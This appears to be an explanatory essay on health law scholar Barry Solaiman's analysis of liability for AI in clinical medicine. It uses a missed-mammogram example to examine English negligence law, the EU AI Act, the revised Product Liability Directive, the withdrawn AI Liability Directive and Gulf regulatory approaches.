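# Barry Solaiman on Liability and Legal Uncertainty for AI in Clinical Medicine

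## 2023: guidelines multiply while binding law lags

Barry Solaiman is a health law scholar who studies how legal systems should deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, particularly who should be responsible when an AI system contributes to a patient's injury. In *From Bench to Bedside*, Solaiman (2025) reports that 65 percent of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used AI, and that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) uses it to help radiologists read mammograms and to identify emergency patients at risk. He expects the benefits to outweigh the harms. But with such widespread use, some harm will occur, and most of the law that would apply to it is older than the technology.

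Solaiman grew up in northeast England and took a doctorate in law at Cambridge. In 2017 he moved to Doha to help develop a new law school at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, where he became associate dean. By April 2026 he had left and was an adjunct lecturer at Northwestern University in Qatar, according to BMJ Future Health's *The world can learn from Qatar* (2026). He and I. Glenn Cohen edited the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024). His Harvard Medical School profile, the HMS Center for Bioethics' *Barry Solaiman, PhD*, lists him as a former editor-in-chief of *Medicine and Law* and a member of a World Health Organization (WHO) working group on regulating AI in health. At a seminar for clinicians in August 2023, he asked who is responsible if a clinician relies on generative AI and something goes wrong, according to The Peninsula's *WCM-Q discusses legal and ethical issues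 of generative AI in healthcare* (2023).

### A missed diagnosis

Suppose an AI tool marks a woman's mammogram as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the hospital sends her home. A year later, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first image and has since spread. The possible defendants are the radiologist, the hospital and the company that made the tool.

She would claim negligence against the radiologist, and would have to show that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby harmed her. Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, describes much the same steps for American courts. The standard of care is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a competent professional in the circumstances. English judges have applied it to doctors through the *Bolam* test since 1957. Under that test, a doctor who follows a practice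 accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent. The patient in *Bolam* had been severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint, but he lost because acceptable practice varied at the time. Forty years later, *Bolitho* made explicit that the medical opinion a doctor relies on must have a logical basis, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

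An employer is also liable for wrongs its staff commit in their work. This vicarious liability lets the woman sue the hospital for the radiologist's negligence. It does not cover the tool's own error because an AI tool is not a person, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out.

That leaves product liability, a maker's liability for harm from a defective product. It is "strict" when the injured person need not prove fault. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is hard to apply to pure software. AI inside radiology equipment might count as a product, but a chatbot might not, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on new guidance about English law.

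Now suppose that the radiologist reasonably trusted the tool and the tool was wrong. The negligence claim against the radiologist fails, and so does the vicarious claim against the hospital. Clyde & Co expect patients in this position to claim against the developer, but the statute is least clear about such claims. The woman may still have a direct claim against the hospital, because an NHS trust owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, and it is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its tool was defective. Even then, she must prove what would probably have happened with proper care, and it may be hard to reconstruct what a properly used tool would have shown.

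All these claims rest on hard law, which is binding and enforceable. Most of what public bodies had written about medical AI by 2023 was soft law, which is guidance without legal force. Solaiman tries to explain why in his article of that year.

### From AI to law in four stages

In the abstract of *From 'AI to Law' in Healthcare*, Solaiman (2023) divides the path from a new technology to new legislation into four stages. In the first, AI enters the health system and raises legal problems of autonomy, explainability and bias. He explains these problems in a later article. An autonomous system interprets a scan without human input, which makes it unclear who made the decision. Some systems also keep learning after a regulator has approved them, so the same scan may get a different answer the next year. Explainability matters because a court can ask a radiologist why a scan looked clear, but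 even computer scientists can struggle to explain a result from black-box AI, whose users cannot follow or check how it gets from input to output. Bias enters through the data a system learns from.

In the second stage, legal scholars read the existing rules, mainly those of tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence), to see how far they will adapt. Solaiman argues that they adapt only to a point, after which a legislature has to act. One example, which he discusses in 2025, is the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients about a device by warning the doctor who prescribes it. The rule assumes the doctor understands the device well enough to pass the warning on. Solaiman quotes the law scholar Nicholson Price, who asks whether the rule must give way once doctors cannot understand all the technologies they use. A court could demand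 fuller warnings from the manufacturer, but these don't help much if the doctor still cannot follow what the system is doing.

The third stage, named in the article's subtitle, is "the proliferation of global guidelines". With no legislation in place, governments and bodies such as the WHO, the NHS and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, write policies and guidelines as a "stopgap measure". In 2021, for example, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles of good practice for machine learning, including that study data should represent the patients a device is for. Solaiman was himself writing soft law at this stage, as leader of a project on guidelines for health AI researchers in Qatar. Policies and guidelines also inform the research and official consultations that lead to new laws in the fourth stage. His example of such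 a law was the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when the article appeared.

Solaiman's subtitle refers to "a void of legal uncertainty", and he concedes that the process is slow and highly complex, but he argues that the process is necessary because the challenge AI poses is unique. Presumably, he thinks a legislature acting at the first stage would be writing rules for problems nobody had yet identified.

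This is plausible as a description. The claim of necessity is harder to defend because it assumes that existing law runs out and that legislation then follows, and England is a difficult case for both assumptions. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes legal statements on new technology, concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). If the Taskforce is right, a country can stop at Solaiman's second stage and fill in the detail with guidance. "Void" is then too strong a word, at least for England, where the woman with the missed tumour has several claims open to her. "Uncertainty" fits better. The Law Gazette reported that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who launched the statement, spoke of "genuine uncertainty"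 among commentators about how the common law applies to AI, and of an area "where few cases have reached the courts". The Taskforce's statement is itself soft law. It gives an expert opinion on what judges would probably do, but does not bind them.

*Cracking the code* (Nunnelley, Flood and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough count of how many other writers share Solaiman's view that existing law needs more than adaptation. The researchers searched eight databases for work in English or French, published between January 2012 and July 2021, that discussed legal concerns about AI in health. They screened 18,168 records and kept 432. Law students copied out each legal concern and proposed solution word for word, and the team sorted the results by the faculty of the corresponding author. This scoping review maps what the literature contains and does not test whether the proposals would work.

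Authors in law and medicine most often worried that regulation would be unclear, inconsistent or heavy-handed. The next most common concern was liability among legal authors and privacy among medical authors. When legal authors discussed solutions, 34 percent of the discussions concerned new legislation and 22 percent concerned reform of existing law. Medical authors most often discussed voluntary improvements (33 percent), followed by new legislation (23 percent), and they brought up professional guidelines and mandatory training more often than legal authors did. Legal authors more often predicted that doctors' liability would shrink as AI became part of the standard of care, while medical authors worried that judges would call reliance on AI negligent.

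The legal half of this fits Solaiman's second stage fairly well. The medical half fits his third stage less well, because many of those authors seem to see measures short of legislation as a solution in their own right rather than a stopgap until legislation arrives. However, the percentages count discussions, which do not necessarily indicate support. Computer scientists and engineers, who build the systems, each contributed only 4 percent of the discussions of legal issues. Nunnelley and colleagues do not cite Solaiman, and their search closed two years before his article, so they give an independent picture of the literature he was describing.

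### What the WHO left out

By December 2025 Solaiman had become more critical of the results of this process. In *From Bench to Bedside* he again traces the path from AI to law, dates its start to about 2020, and judges that the results "miss the mark for health care". He criticizes, among other documents, the WHO's *Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health*, published in 2023, the same year as his four stages. It covers documentation and transparency, risk management, intended use and validation, data quality, privacy, and collaboration between the parties. Solaiman grants that the recommendations are comprehensive but objects that they remain technical, because they contain no patient-centred mechanisms of accountability and redress and do not explicitly incorporate the doctrines of medical law.

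In the mammogram case, a regulator who followed the WHO document would ask how the maker had validated the tool, on which patients, and how it planned to catch errors after release. Sound validation and monitoring might have prevented the injury, but none of those six topics covers where the injured woman can complain or who should compensate her.

The WHO cannot create a right to compensation in any country, since redress is a matter for national law. But it could recommend that countries provide such a right, and it is fair to criticise its silence on the point. Solaiman sits on the WHO working group, but neither BMJ Future Health nor the HMS Center for Bioethics gives the date he joined, so his membership does not show that he contributed to the 2023 document.

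### Guidelines as evidence

Soft law such as guidelines can acquire legal effect without legislation, because judges use it to decide what reasonable care requires. This is a more basic problem with calling guidelines a stopgap.

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, writes that patients in England often lose negligence claims for lack of proof, since clinical decisions are complex and the doctor knows far more about them than the patient does. English courts once shifted the burden of proof onto some defendants, but later pulled back from this. Judges have come to rely instead on clinical guidelines, such as those of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatment. Berz takes the High Court's decision in *C v North Cumbria University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2014) to show that a doctor who followed the guidance will ordinarily have strong evidence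 of reasonable practice, unless the guidance is demonstrably flawed. She also cites the High Court's decision in *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), under which a departure from the guidance calls for an explanation, and without one the court may infer negligence.

The Taskforce expects courts to treat AI in the same way. A judge would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done and take any applicable regulatory guidelines into account, as Clyde & Co report. If a guideline called for radiologists to read every scan themselves before looking at the tool's answer, and the woman's radiologist had not done so, her lawyers would cite that guideline first.

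Berz cites Solaiman's later article with Abeer Malik on European law when she warns that decision-making authority may drift from clinicians to opaque systems. She bases her account of guidelines on the case law and is not replying to his four stages.

The objection is still a good one, but it applies only to some guidelines. NICE tells clinicians what to do with a patient, which is what a court needs to know in a negligence case. The WHO's 2023 document and the FDA's principles mostly concern how manufacturers should build and monitor a device and what regulators should check. They might help a claimant who sues the manufacturer, but they offer little guidance on what a radiologist should do with a particular scan. Solaiman had documents of this sort in mind when he wrote of a stopgap.

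The legal effect of guidelines does not always favour the patient. A guideline that allowed radiologists to rely on the tool for routine screening would give the woman's radiologist a strong defence, leaving her worse off than if there were no guideline. The number of guidelines may add to the problem. Under *Bolam*, a defendant needs the support of only one responsible body of opinion. Where respectable bodies disagree about how closely to check an AI system, a doctor could therefore win by relying on the most permissive guideline, provided it meets the demand for logic in *Bolitho*. Guidelines are soft law that can carry real weight in court, but they do not supply the redress that Solaiman finds missing.

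The mechanism also depends on people bringing claims and judges deciding them. Stanford HAI observes that few injury claims over medical AI have led to judicial opinions. For most systems, therefore, no court has yet ruled on which guidelines count or how much. Some organizations that represent doctors want legislation too. Phillips (2026) reports in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that Medical Protection, which defends doctors against such claims, has called for law reform to close a liability gap where AI recommendations influence a doctor's decision.

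## 2024: claims against doctors, hospitals and developers in Europe

In the United States, the woman with the missed tumour would have the same three possible defendants, and her claim against the radiologist would again depend on whether the radiologist met the standard of care, whatever the tool recommended. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so to hold the hospital liable for the radiologist, she may have to show that it presented the radiologist as part of its own staff. She could also claim that the hospital itself was careless in choosing the tool, for instance because nobody asked how the developer had validated it. As of 2024, no American court appears to have ruled on a claim of this kind involving AI.

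Against the developer, she could allege negligence or rely on strict product liability. American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to health-care software, mainly because they see the software as only advising a doctor, who makes the decision. Federal law can also block the claim. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), it had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that reached the market by the lighter "510(k)" route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA approval therefore protects developers in some cases but not others, as Solaiman and Malik remark in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* (2024). This protection is limited in practice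 because nearly all the AI devices then on the American market had come through 510(k).

### Power passing to companies

Solaiman wrote the article with Abeer Malik, a colleague at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, and their main concern is who will make decisions about a patient's care. Western doctors once made most of these decisions and often withheld distressing news. Courts and professional bodies have since moved towards patient choice. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court described patients as people with rights and as consumers who make choices.

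Solaiman and Malik see three ways AI could change this. Patients might gain control because they have better information, or doctors might regain it because they could monitor patients at home in ways they couldn't before. Or both might lose control to the private companies that build the systems. Solaiman and Malik worry most about this last outcome, which they call the "equal disempowerment of physicians and patients", a phrase from Shutzberg's work on market forces in medicine.

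A company gains this power through what it builds into a product. Solaiman and Malik give the example of a system that puts prolonging life ahead of reducing suffering. A patient who would choose differently may never learn that the recommendation rests on that preference, and with black-box AI her doctor may not know either. Doctors who rely on such systems for years could also lose the skill to disagree with them. If courts came to treat following AI as part of the standard of care, a possibility Solaiman returned to in 2026, product design would help determine doctors' legal duties.

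### What the AI Act asks of providers and hospitals

The AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. It splits those duties between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a hospital, which uses it. According to Solaiman and Malik, the provider must identify and reduce the system's risks. The provider then judges whether the remaining, "residual" risks are acceptable and informs the deployer about them. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and appoint competent people to oversee it. If those people think the system poses a risk, or if a serious incident occurs, the deployer must stop using it and notify the provider and the authorities.

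The developer of a mammogram tool might set it to raise few false alarms, accept that it will miss some small tumours, and explain this in the instructions. Neither the hospital nor the women whose scans the tool reads would have taken part in that decision. Solaiman and Malik quote Smuha and other critics of the Act, who ask why a provider need not consult the people its system will affect. But the hospital could be liable if the tool starts to miss more tumours than the developer predicted and hospital staff fail to notice. This would be hard to notice because a missed tumour may take a year to come to light, and Solaiman and Malik find that the Act does not clearly explain what counts as a "risk" or a "serious incident" in medicine.

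The hospital still has some control, since it can test the tool on its own patients first or refuse to buy it. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose side effects someone else has judged acceptable, but for drugs a public regulator makes that judgement. High-risk AI enters the European market with a CE mark, which signals conformity with EU rules. Solaiman and Malik object that this system relies heavily on providers to assess themselves.

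That objection is probably overstated for medical devices. Under the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product requires a third-party assessment, so an outside "notified body" will usually have examined a high-risk diagnostic tool. Solaiman and Malik object more convincingly that most notified bodies are private firms and that the public knows little about how they work.

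This scheme gives patients very little. They are not deployers, so the information that providers must supply goes to the hospital. According to Solaiman and Malik, patients have a right to complain about a breach of the Act and to request an explanation of the AI's part in a decision, but no right to object to the decision.

The AI Act's right to an explanation does not extend to most medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, an official page on the Act, the right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes the triage of emergency patients. Someone whom a triage system sent to the back of the queue could ask the hospital to explain, but the woman with the missed tumour could not do so under the Act if her tool was high-risk only because it was a medical device.

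None of the high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model already on sale by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The duties may also be reduced before they take effect, because the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025) set out further changes to the medical-device rules and to the AI Act's list of product laws.

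### Two proposals for compensation

The AI Act does not provide for compensation. In September 2022, the Commission proposed two directives to cover it, which member states would have to write into their own law. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence, and the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD) with strict liability for defective products. Solaiman and Malik assessed both as proposals.

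The AILD would have made a fault-based claim easier for the patient to prove in two ways. First, a court could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system that she suspected of harming her, which might have revealed, for example, that her doctor had ignored the instructions. Second, if she proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that it had. The defendant could have rebutted this "presumption of causality", and she would still have had to show that the output injured her. The AILD would have created no new duties of care, so she would have had to prove a breach of an existing one.

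The revised PLD replaces a directive from 1985. Under both versions the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Solaiman and Malik list several reasons why the old directive suits AI badly. It left unclear whether software was a product. It did not hold a manufacturer liable if the defect arose after the sale, which is a serious gap for a system that keeps learning. It also gave the patient no special help in proving a technical defect, even though the manufacturer held most of the information. The proposed revision addressed all these problems, and they accept that it would let a patient sue a software manufacturer whose device failed to alert the doctor to a heart attack.

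### A prediction that nobody could check

In their harder example, a doctor relies on an output from black-box AI that nobody could check. They take the example and much of the analysis from Duffourc and Gerke (2023). *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* works the example out in more detail. A patient has a cancer that has spread, and her doctors cannot tell where it began. An AI system predicts the origin from a large number of genetic features, and her doctor plans the treatment around that prediction. The prediction is wrong and the patient suffers harm. The system has its CE mark and works as designed. The developer took reasonable care over the design, warnings and monitoring, and the hospital took reasonable care in choosing the system and putting it into use.

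The claim against the doctor fails because a doctor who uses an approved system as its maker intended, with no means of checking its answer, probably breaches no duty. Without a breach, the AILD's presumption does not apply. The result would be different if the doctor had used the system on a type of sample that the instructions excluded. Disclosure might then have exposed the mistake, and the presumption could have linked it to the wrong prediction. If the doctor was careless only after the prediction, for example by ignoring a later test that contradicted it, the AILD would probably not have helped the claimant. Duffourc and Gerke read it as leaving such faults to ordinary national law.

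A claim against the hospital and a negligence claim against the developer fail for much the same reason. Duffourc and Gerke quote the Commission's earlier observation that not everything an AI system does can be judged by duties "designed for human conduct". The developer may have acted reasonably throughout, even though the system learned to rely on a misleading pattern.

Duffourc and Gerke thought the remaining claim, strict liability, would probably fail too under the 2022 proposal. If the system met the safety rules and the patient knew about the AI and its risks, a court might find no defect, because it might regard the system's unreadable reasoning as outside the developer's control. They found a second gap where AI works without a doctor, such as when a system issues the final report on a chest X-ray it classifies as normal. Solaiman and Malik adopt this point as well.

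Duffourc and Gerke note that the patient could have sued a human pathologist who made the same mistake. But, as they acknowledge, she would have won only if the mistake fell below the standard of care. The law leaves many patients uncompensated for reasonable human errors, so a wrong prediction alone does not show that AI has made the patient worse off. She is worse off if no competent pathologist would have made the error, because she could then have sued a human pathologist for carelessness, whereas here nobody was careless.

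Solaiman and Malik conclude from cases like this that liability helps a patient only at the "back end", after the injury, while the AI Act gives her no say at the "front end", when the provider decides which risks are acceptable. Even at the back end, she faces vague legal terms, two directives to choose between and experts she must pay. Solaiman and Malik expect many patients to give up. The difficulty and cost of proof are a more serious problem than the timing, since all compensation comes after the injury and the prospect of paying it gives developers a reason to be careful beforehand.

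### What the final directive changes

The EU adopted the revised PLD, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on 23 October 2024, six weeks after Solaiman and Malik's article appeared. The new directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A tool that a hospital installed in 2025 therefore normally stays under the old law, which does not make clear whether it covers software.

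Suppose the cancer system goes on sale in January 2027. It is a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which now expressly includes software. According to the directive's recitals, which help judges interpret its articles, software in the cloud is also a product, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

The recitals also address the argument that a manufacturer cannot control a black box's reasoning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. This weakens Duffourc and Gerke's suggestion that a developer might escape liability because the patient knew the risks, and it partly answers Solaiman and Malik's question about how detailed a warning must be.

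Under the European Union's final text, a developer cannot argue in its defence that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software or updates within the developer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer has control if it is able to supply updates. It also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor contributed to the harm.

The rules on proof have improved the most. Once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but the disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. The court presumes that the system was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Until August 2028, the patient will usually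 have to find that rule in medical device law, because the AI Act's high-risk duties will not yet apply.

A claimant has another route if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. She then needs to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury, and the court presumes the defect or the causal link unless the developer rebuts the presumption. Under the European Union's recitals, machine learning and innovative medical devices can be sources of such difficulty, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system's characteristics make proof harder. This addresses much of Solaiman and Malik's concern about having to prove what happened inside a black box.

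Holmberg, a legal researcher at Lund University, is less optimistic. In *AI in Healthcare and the Liability Vacuum in EU Law*, Holmberg warns that courts in one country may find a system complex enough for the presumption while courts in another do not, and that manufacturers may avoid the stricter countries. Some variation seems likely at first, but the recitals describe systems like the cancer predictor closely enough that a court would need a good reason to refuse the presumption. Member states must also publish final appeal judgments under the directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, which should help courts notice when their rulings diverge.

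The final directive does not settle what "defective" means for a system that everyone expects to be wrong sometimes. The test is the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose the cancer system identifies the correct origin in 90 cases out of 100, more than specialists do, and the developer has reported this honestly. For the ten patients who get a wrong answer, the product may still not be defective. Solaiman and Malik raised this problem, writing that it can be hard to separate acceptable from unacceptable outcomes in health care. A patient would have a better claim if disclosure showed that the system was much less accurate on tumours like hers, or that its accuracy had fallen since the tests. She could prove either without an explanation of how the system produces its answers.

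Even then, the developer can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence should fail where a better trial would have exposed the errors, even if the developer cannot explain its own system, because people can discover that a system is unreliable without knowing why.

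### What patients lost with the AILD

The AILD never became law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Holmberg reports that Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's blog post *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) and the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

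The revised PLD helps patients most when the AI system itself is defective, although Holmberg argues that the AILD's withdrawal leaves their legal position unclear in such cases. The withdrawal makes little difference in the cancer case, because the AILD's presumption required a breach of duty and nobody had committed one.

Patients lose most when they cannot prove a mistake that their doctor or hospital made. If a hospital ignored the developer's instructions and let untrained staff run the cancer system, the AILD would have allowed a court to order the hospital to disclose its records and to presume that its failure had led to the wrong prediction. The revised PLD provides neither disclosure nor this presumption against a hospital that only used the system. It could apply to a hospital that built its own tool or substantially modified one it had bought, because such a hospital may count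 as a manufacturer.

The withdrawal removes one of Solaiman and Malik's objections, that patients would struggle to choose between two overlapping directives, but it worsens the problems of proof and fragmentation they raised. Claims against the doctor and the hospital now depend on each country's rules about fault, evidence and causation, so two patients harmed in the same way by the same system could get different results in different countries.

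## 2025: a proposal for rules from research to bedside

Liability law applies only after an injury, but the rules in Solaiman's next proposal would apply years earlier, when researchers are still choosing a system's training data.

Solaiman and five co-authors introduced the True Lifecycle Approach (TLA) in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and he set it out at length that December in *From Bench to Bedside*. Under the TLA, a country would govern health AI through research, market approval and clinical use, with protections from medical law and bioethics built into each phase. He calls the approach "true" because he thinks other lifecycle frameworks, including the FDA's, cover only some of the stages. In Diplomatic Courier's *A True Lifecycle Approach for Governing Healthcare AI*, he complains that the frameworks for approving devices overlook malpractice liability. He adds in WISE's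 *Beyond the Hype* that unclear liability is already built into a system by the time regulators step in. For instance, if nobody recorded which women's scans a mammogram tool learned from, a patient whose tumour it missed will struggle to show that the developer was careless.

Solaiman believes the TLA could work anywhere because the principles of medical law are largely universal. Doctors everywhere seek consent, though in the West they seek it from individual patients and in China and the Middle East they often involve the family. The duty not to harm patients appears in most countries as a duty of care. The argument is weaker for compensation. As he notes, New Zealand and the Nordic countries pay injured patients without finding anyone liable, while most countries require fault. Two countries can agree that a hospital owed the woman with the missed tumour careful treatment but disagree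 about who should pay her, so a government that adopts the TLA still has to settle that question.

### Research: a checklist from Qatar

The example for the research phase is Qatar's *Research Guidelines for Healthcare AI Development*, published in 2025. Solaiman led the project at Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), with the Ministry of Public Health as official adviser. The guidelines are a non-binding checklist of about fifty pages. A research team uses it to record what its system is for, which patients it should serve, how accurate it has to be and whether its use of data complies with Qatari law. The team also considers ethnicity, citizenship and language, because AI training data often under-represent people in the Middle East.

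On accountability, the guidelines draw on Islamic bioethics and hold humans responsible rather than machines. Mohammed Ghaly, a professor of Islam and biomedical ethics at HBKU and a co-author of the *npj* paper, defended this view at a Doha health summit, arguing that a machine, however smart, "cannot be responsible for any mistakes" (WISH, *Humans, not AI, are always accountable for healthcare decisions*, 2024). He expects responsibility to extend beyond the physician to developers, programmers and data scientists, which he calls "collective liability". In *AI and Healthcare Ethics*, he leaves open whether this would work better than corporate liability, where the institution answers for the harm. An injured patient would probably prefer corporate liability, because she could claim against one institution without first working out who made the mistake.

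The checklist could still help her prove a claim. A court can order a developer to disclose only documents that exist, and a completed checklist would show what accuracy the researchers had accepted and which groups of patients were missing from their data. But the guidelines are non-binding, so they cannot require researchers to fill it in or give her a right to see it. A careful record may also help the developer as evidence of reasonable care.

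### Approval: binding and advisory rules in Saudi Arabia

In 2022, the Saudi Food and Drug Authority issued MDS-G010, its guidance on medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers need the agency's authorization to sell such a device. They must show that the device's benefits outweigh the remaining risks, and they must monitor its safety and performance once it is in use. The guidance also contains advice adapted from the WHO. Manufacturers "should", for example, measure outcomes that matter to patients and produce evidence that the device will perform equally well across populations and sites.

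Solaiman praises this mixture because it lets a regulator fill gaps in its binding rules with good practice from elsewhere. He concedes that it may blur accountability, since it can be hard to tell whether a manufacturer has broken the law or only fallen short of best practice. For example, a manufacturer might test its mammogram tool at one hospital, and the tool might then miss more tumours at another. The advice about evidence from different sites is only a "should", so a patient would have to rely on the more general duty to keep risks acceptable to show that the manufacturer broke a rule. The EU's revised PLD makes a similar distinction. Breach of a mandatory safety rule is one of several grounds for presuming a defect, but a departure from advice is not.

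A later study, *From principles to binding rules* (Alqheedan, 2026), used nineteen policy documents to compare Saudi Arabia, the EU, the United States and China on ten aspects of governance. Each aspect scored 0 if absent, 1 if partial or non-binding, and 2 if binding. Saudi Arabia scored 15 out of 20, behind the EU with 16 and ahead of the United States with 14 and China with 6. It got full marks for legal force, although it had no binding health law specific to AI, because manufacturers must meet the authority's guidance to get their devices authorized. This scale is too coarse to show the mixture of "must" and "should" that Solaiman points out.

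The ten aspects do not include liability or compensation, so a country could score 20 even if an injured patient there had nobody to claim from. The EU's score also does not reflect the revised PLD, which was not among the nineteen documents. Alqheedan notes separately that the ethics documents he reviewed lack mechanisms for liability and patient redress, and recommends adding them to the Saudi criteria for authorizing devices.

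Alqheedan did all the scoring himself, which he calls the study's most significant limitation. As a check, he scored 12 of the 40 items again without looking at his earlier marks, and 10 matched. This shows he was fairly consistent, but another reader might have interpreted the documents differently. He first gave Saudi Arabia 16 points, level with the EU, but took one away after noticing he had counted manufacturers' internal audits as independent checks. When he varied the weights of the ten aspects at random, the full ranking held in only 53.5 percent of trials. China's last place is fairly secure, but the order of the other three is not. Alqheedan cites the TLA as earlier work on the Gulf and does not assess it.

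### Clinical use: penalties in Dubai and Abu Dhabi

Dubai and Abu Dhabi call their rules for AI in clinical use "policies", but they are binding and carry penalties. They apply to health-care providers, insurers, drug manufacturers, researchers and developers that use local health data. Dubai's policy covers all AI for health care, so it should also cover software for tasks such as staff scheduling and bed management, which often needs no approval as a medical device but can still affect patients.

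Under Dubai's policy, the designers, researchers, developers, operators and end users of an AI system must agree on who is accountable for its outputs. In the mammogram case, the hospital and the developer would have agreed in advance who was accountable for a missed tumour. This could spare the woman a long dispute between two defendants who blame each other. But she has no part in the agreement, and a powerful developer could insist that the hospital or the radiologist bear the risk. She would also need to know the agreement's terms, and a court would have to decide whether they limited her choice of defendant. Solaiman does not resolve these points.

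End users must also report incidents to the Dubai Health Authority, which can audit, inspect and impose sanctions. Sanctions do not compensate the patient, but an incident report might give her useful evidence if she can obtain it and it contains enough detail. Solaiman cites research on the FDA's database of device problems, where more than 90 percent of reports about AI devices listed the problem as a "malfunction", with little information about how serious it was.

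Abu Dhabi's Department of Health has since issued more detailed rules in its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025). Every AI system must have a designated owner, and named people or teams must monitor its outputs and report harm. Hospitals must log decisions and changes so that they can trace each one to a responsible party. These rules would help a patient find out who was supposed to be monitoring the mammogram tool when its performance fell. The standard uses "must" for most of these duties, but it uses "should" for clinicians retaining ultimate decision-making authority, so it is unclear whether a hospital may ever let the AI make the final decision. Where the clinician has that authority, a court is likely to look first at the clinician when something goes wrong.

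### Certification as a defence

The project behind Qatar's guidelines also aimed to develop a certification process, according to HBKU's *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Medicine Health Technologies*. Researchers would submit the completed checklist to a committee, which would review and certify the system. The team built a mock website for this but did not settle whether certification was the best method. Solaiman would ideally like an expert committee within the ministry or approved by it. He suggests that the ministry could require certification for government funding or access to national health data. It could also offer legal safeguards to those who buy certified systems, such as letting them use certification as a defence against claims for harm caused by the AI.

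He does not specify whether this defence would protect only the hospital that bought the system or the developer too. If it protected only the hospital, the woman with the missed tumour could still sue the developer. If it protected both, she could sue only the radiologist, and that claim would fail if the radiologist had reasonably trusted the tool. Without a compensation scheme, she would then get nothing, even if she could prove that a defect in the tool had harmed her.

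American law can already have this effect when a device has passed the FDA's strictest review, but the FDA examines the finished device, while Qatar's committee would look mainly at how researchers developed it. A system that keeps learning, or moves to a hospital with different patients, may become less accurate after certification, and a hospital with a complete defence would have less reason to check. At the very least, the defence should not cover a hospital's own mistakes, such as letting untrained staff use the system, or a developer's failure to act on signs of trouble. It would be better to treat certification as evidence of reasonable care, much as English courts treat NICE guidance. The patient could then rebut it with evidence that the system had become unreliable.

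### Compensation without fault

Solaiman seems to recognize the difficulty, because he immediately adds that "perhaps a no-fault scheme could operate" where a certified system that followed best practices causes harm. With both the defence and the scheme in place, patients would give up some claims in exchange for compensation without having to prove fault. The scheme would also help the patient in Duffourc and Gerke's cancer example, who received a wrong prediction although nobody had been careless.

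He gives the suggestion half a sentence and does not say who would pay for the scheme or how much patients would receive. The woman would presumably still have to prove that the missed diagnosis had made her worse off, which is hard if her cancer might have spread anyway. A scheme limited to certified AI would also pay a patient whom the AI misdiagnosed but not one whose doctor made the same reasonable mistake. A scheme for all medical injuries would treat both patients alike but cost much more.

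The "perhaps" attached to the compensation scheme matters because a ministry can create a defence at almost no cost to itself, whereas compensation needs a budget. If a government introduced the defence first and delayed the scheme, some patients would be worse off than under ordinary liability law.

### An AI bill of rights and appeals

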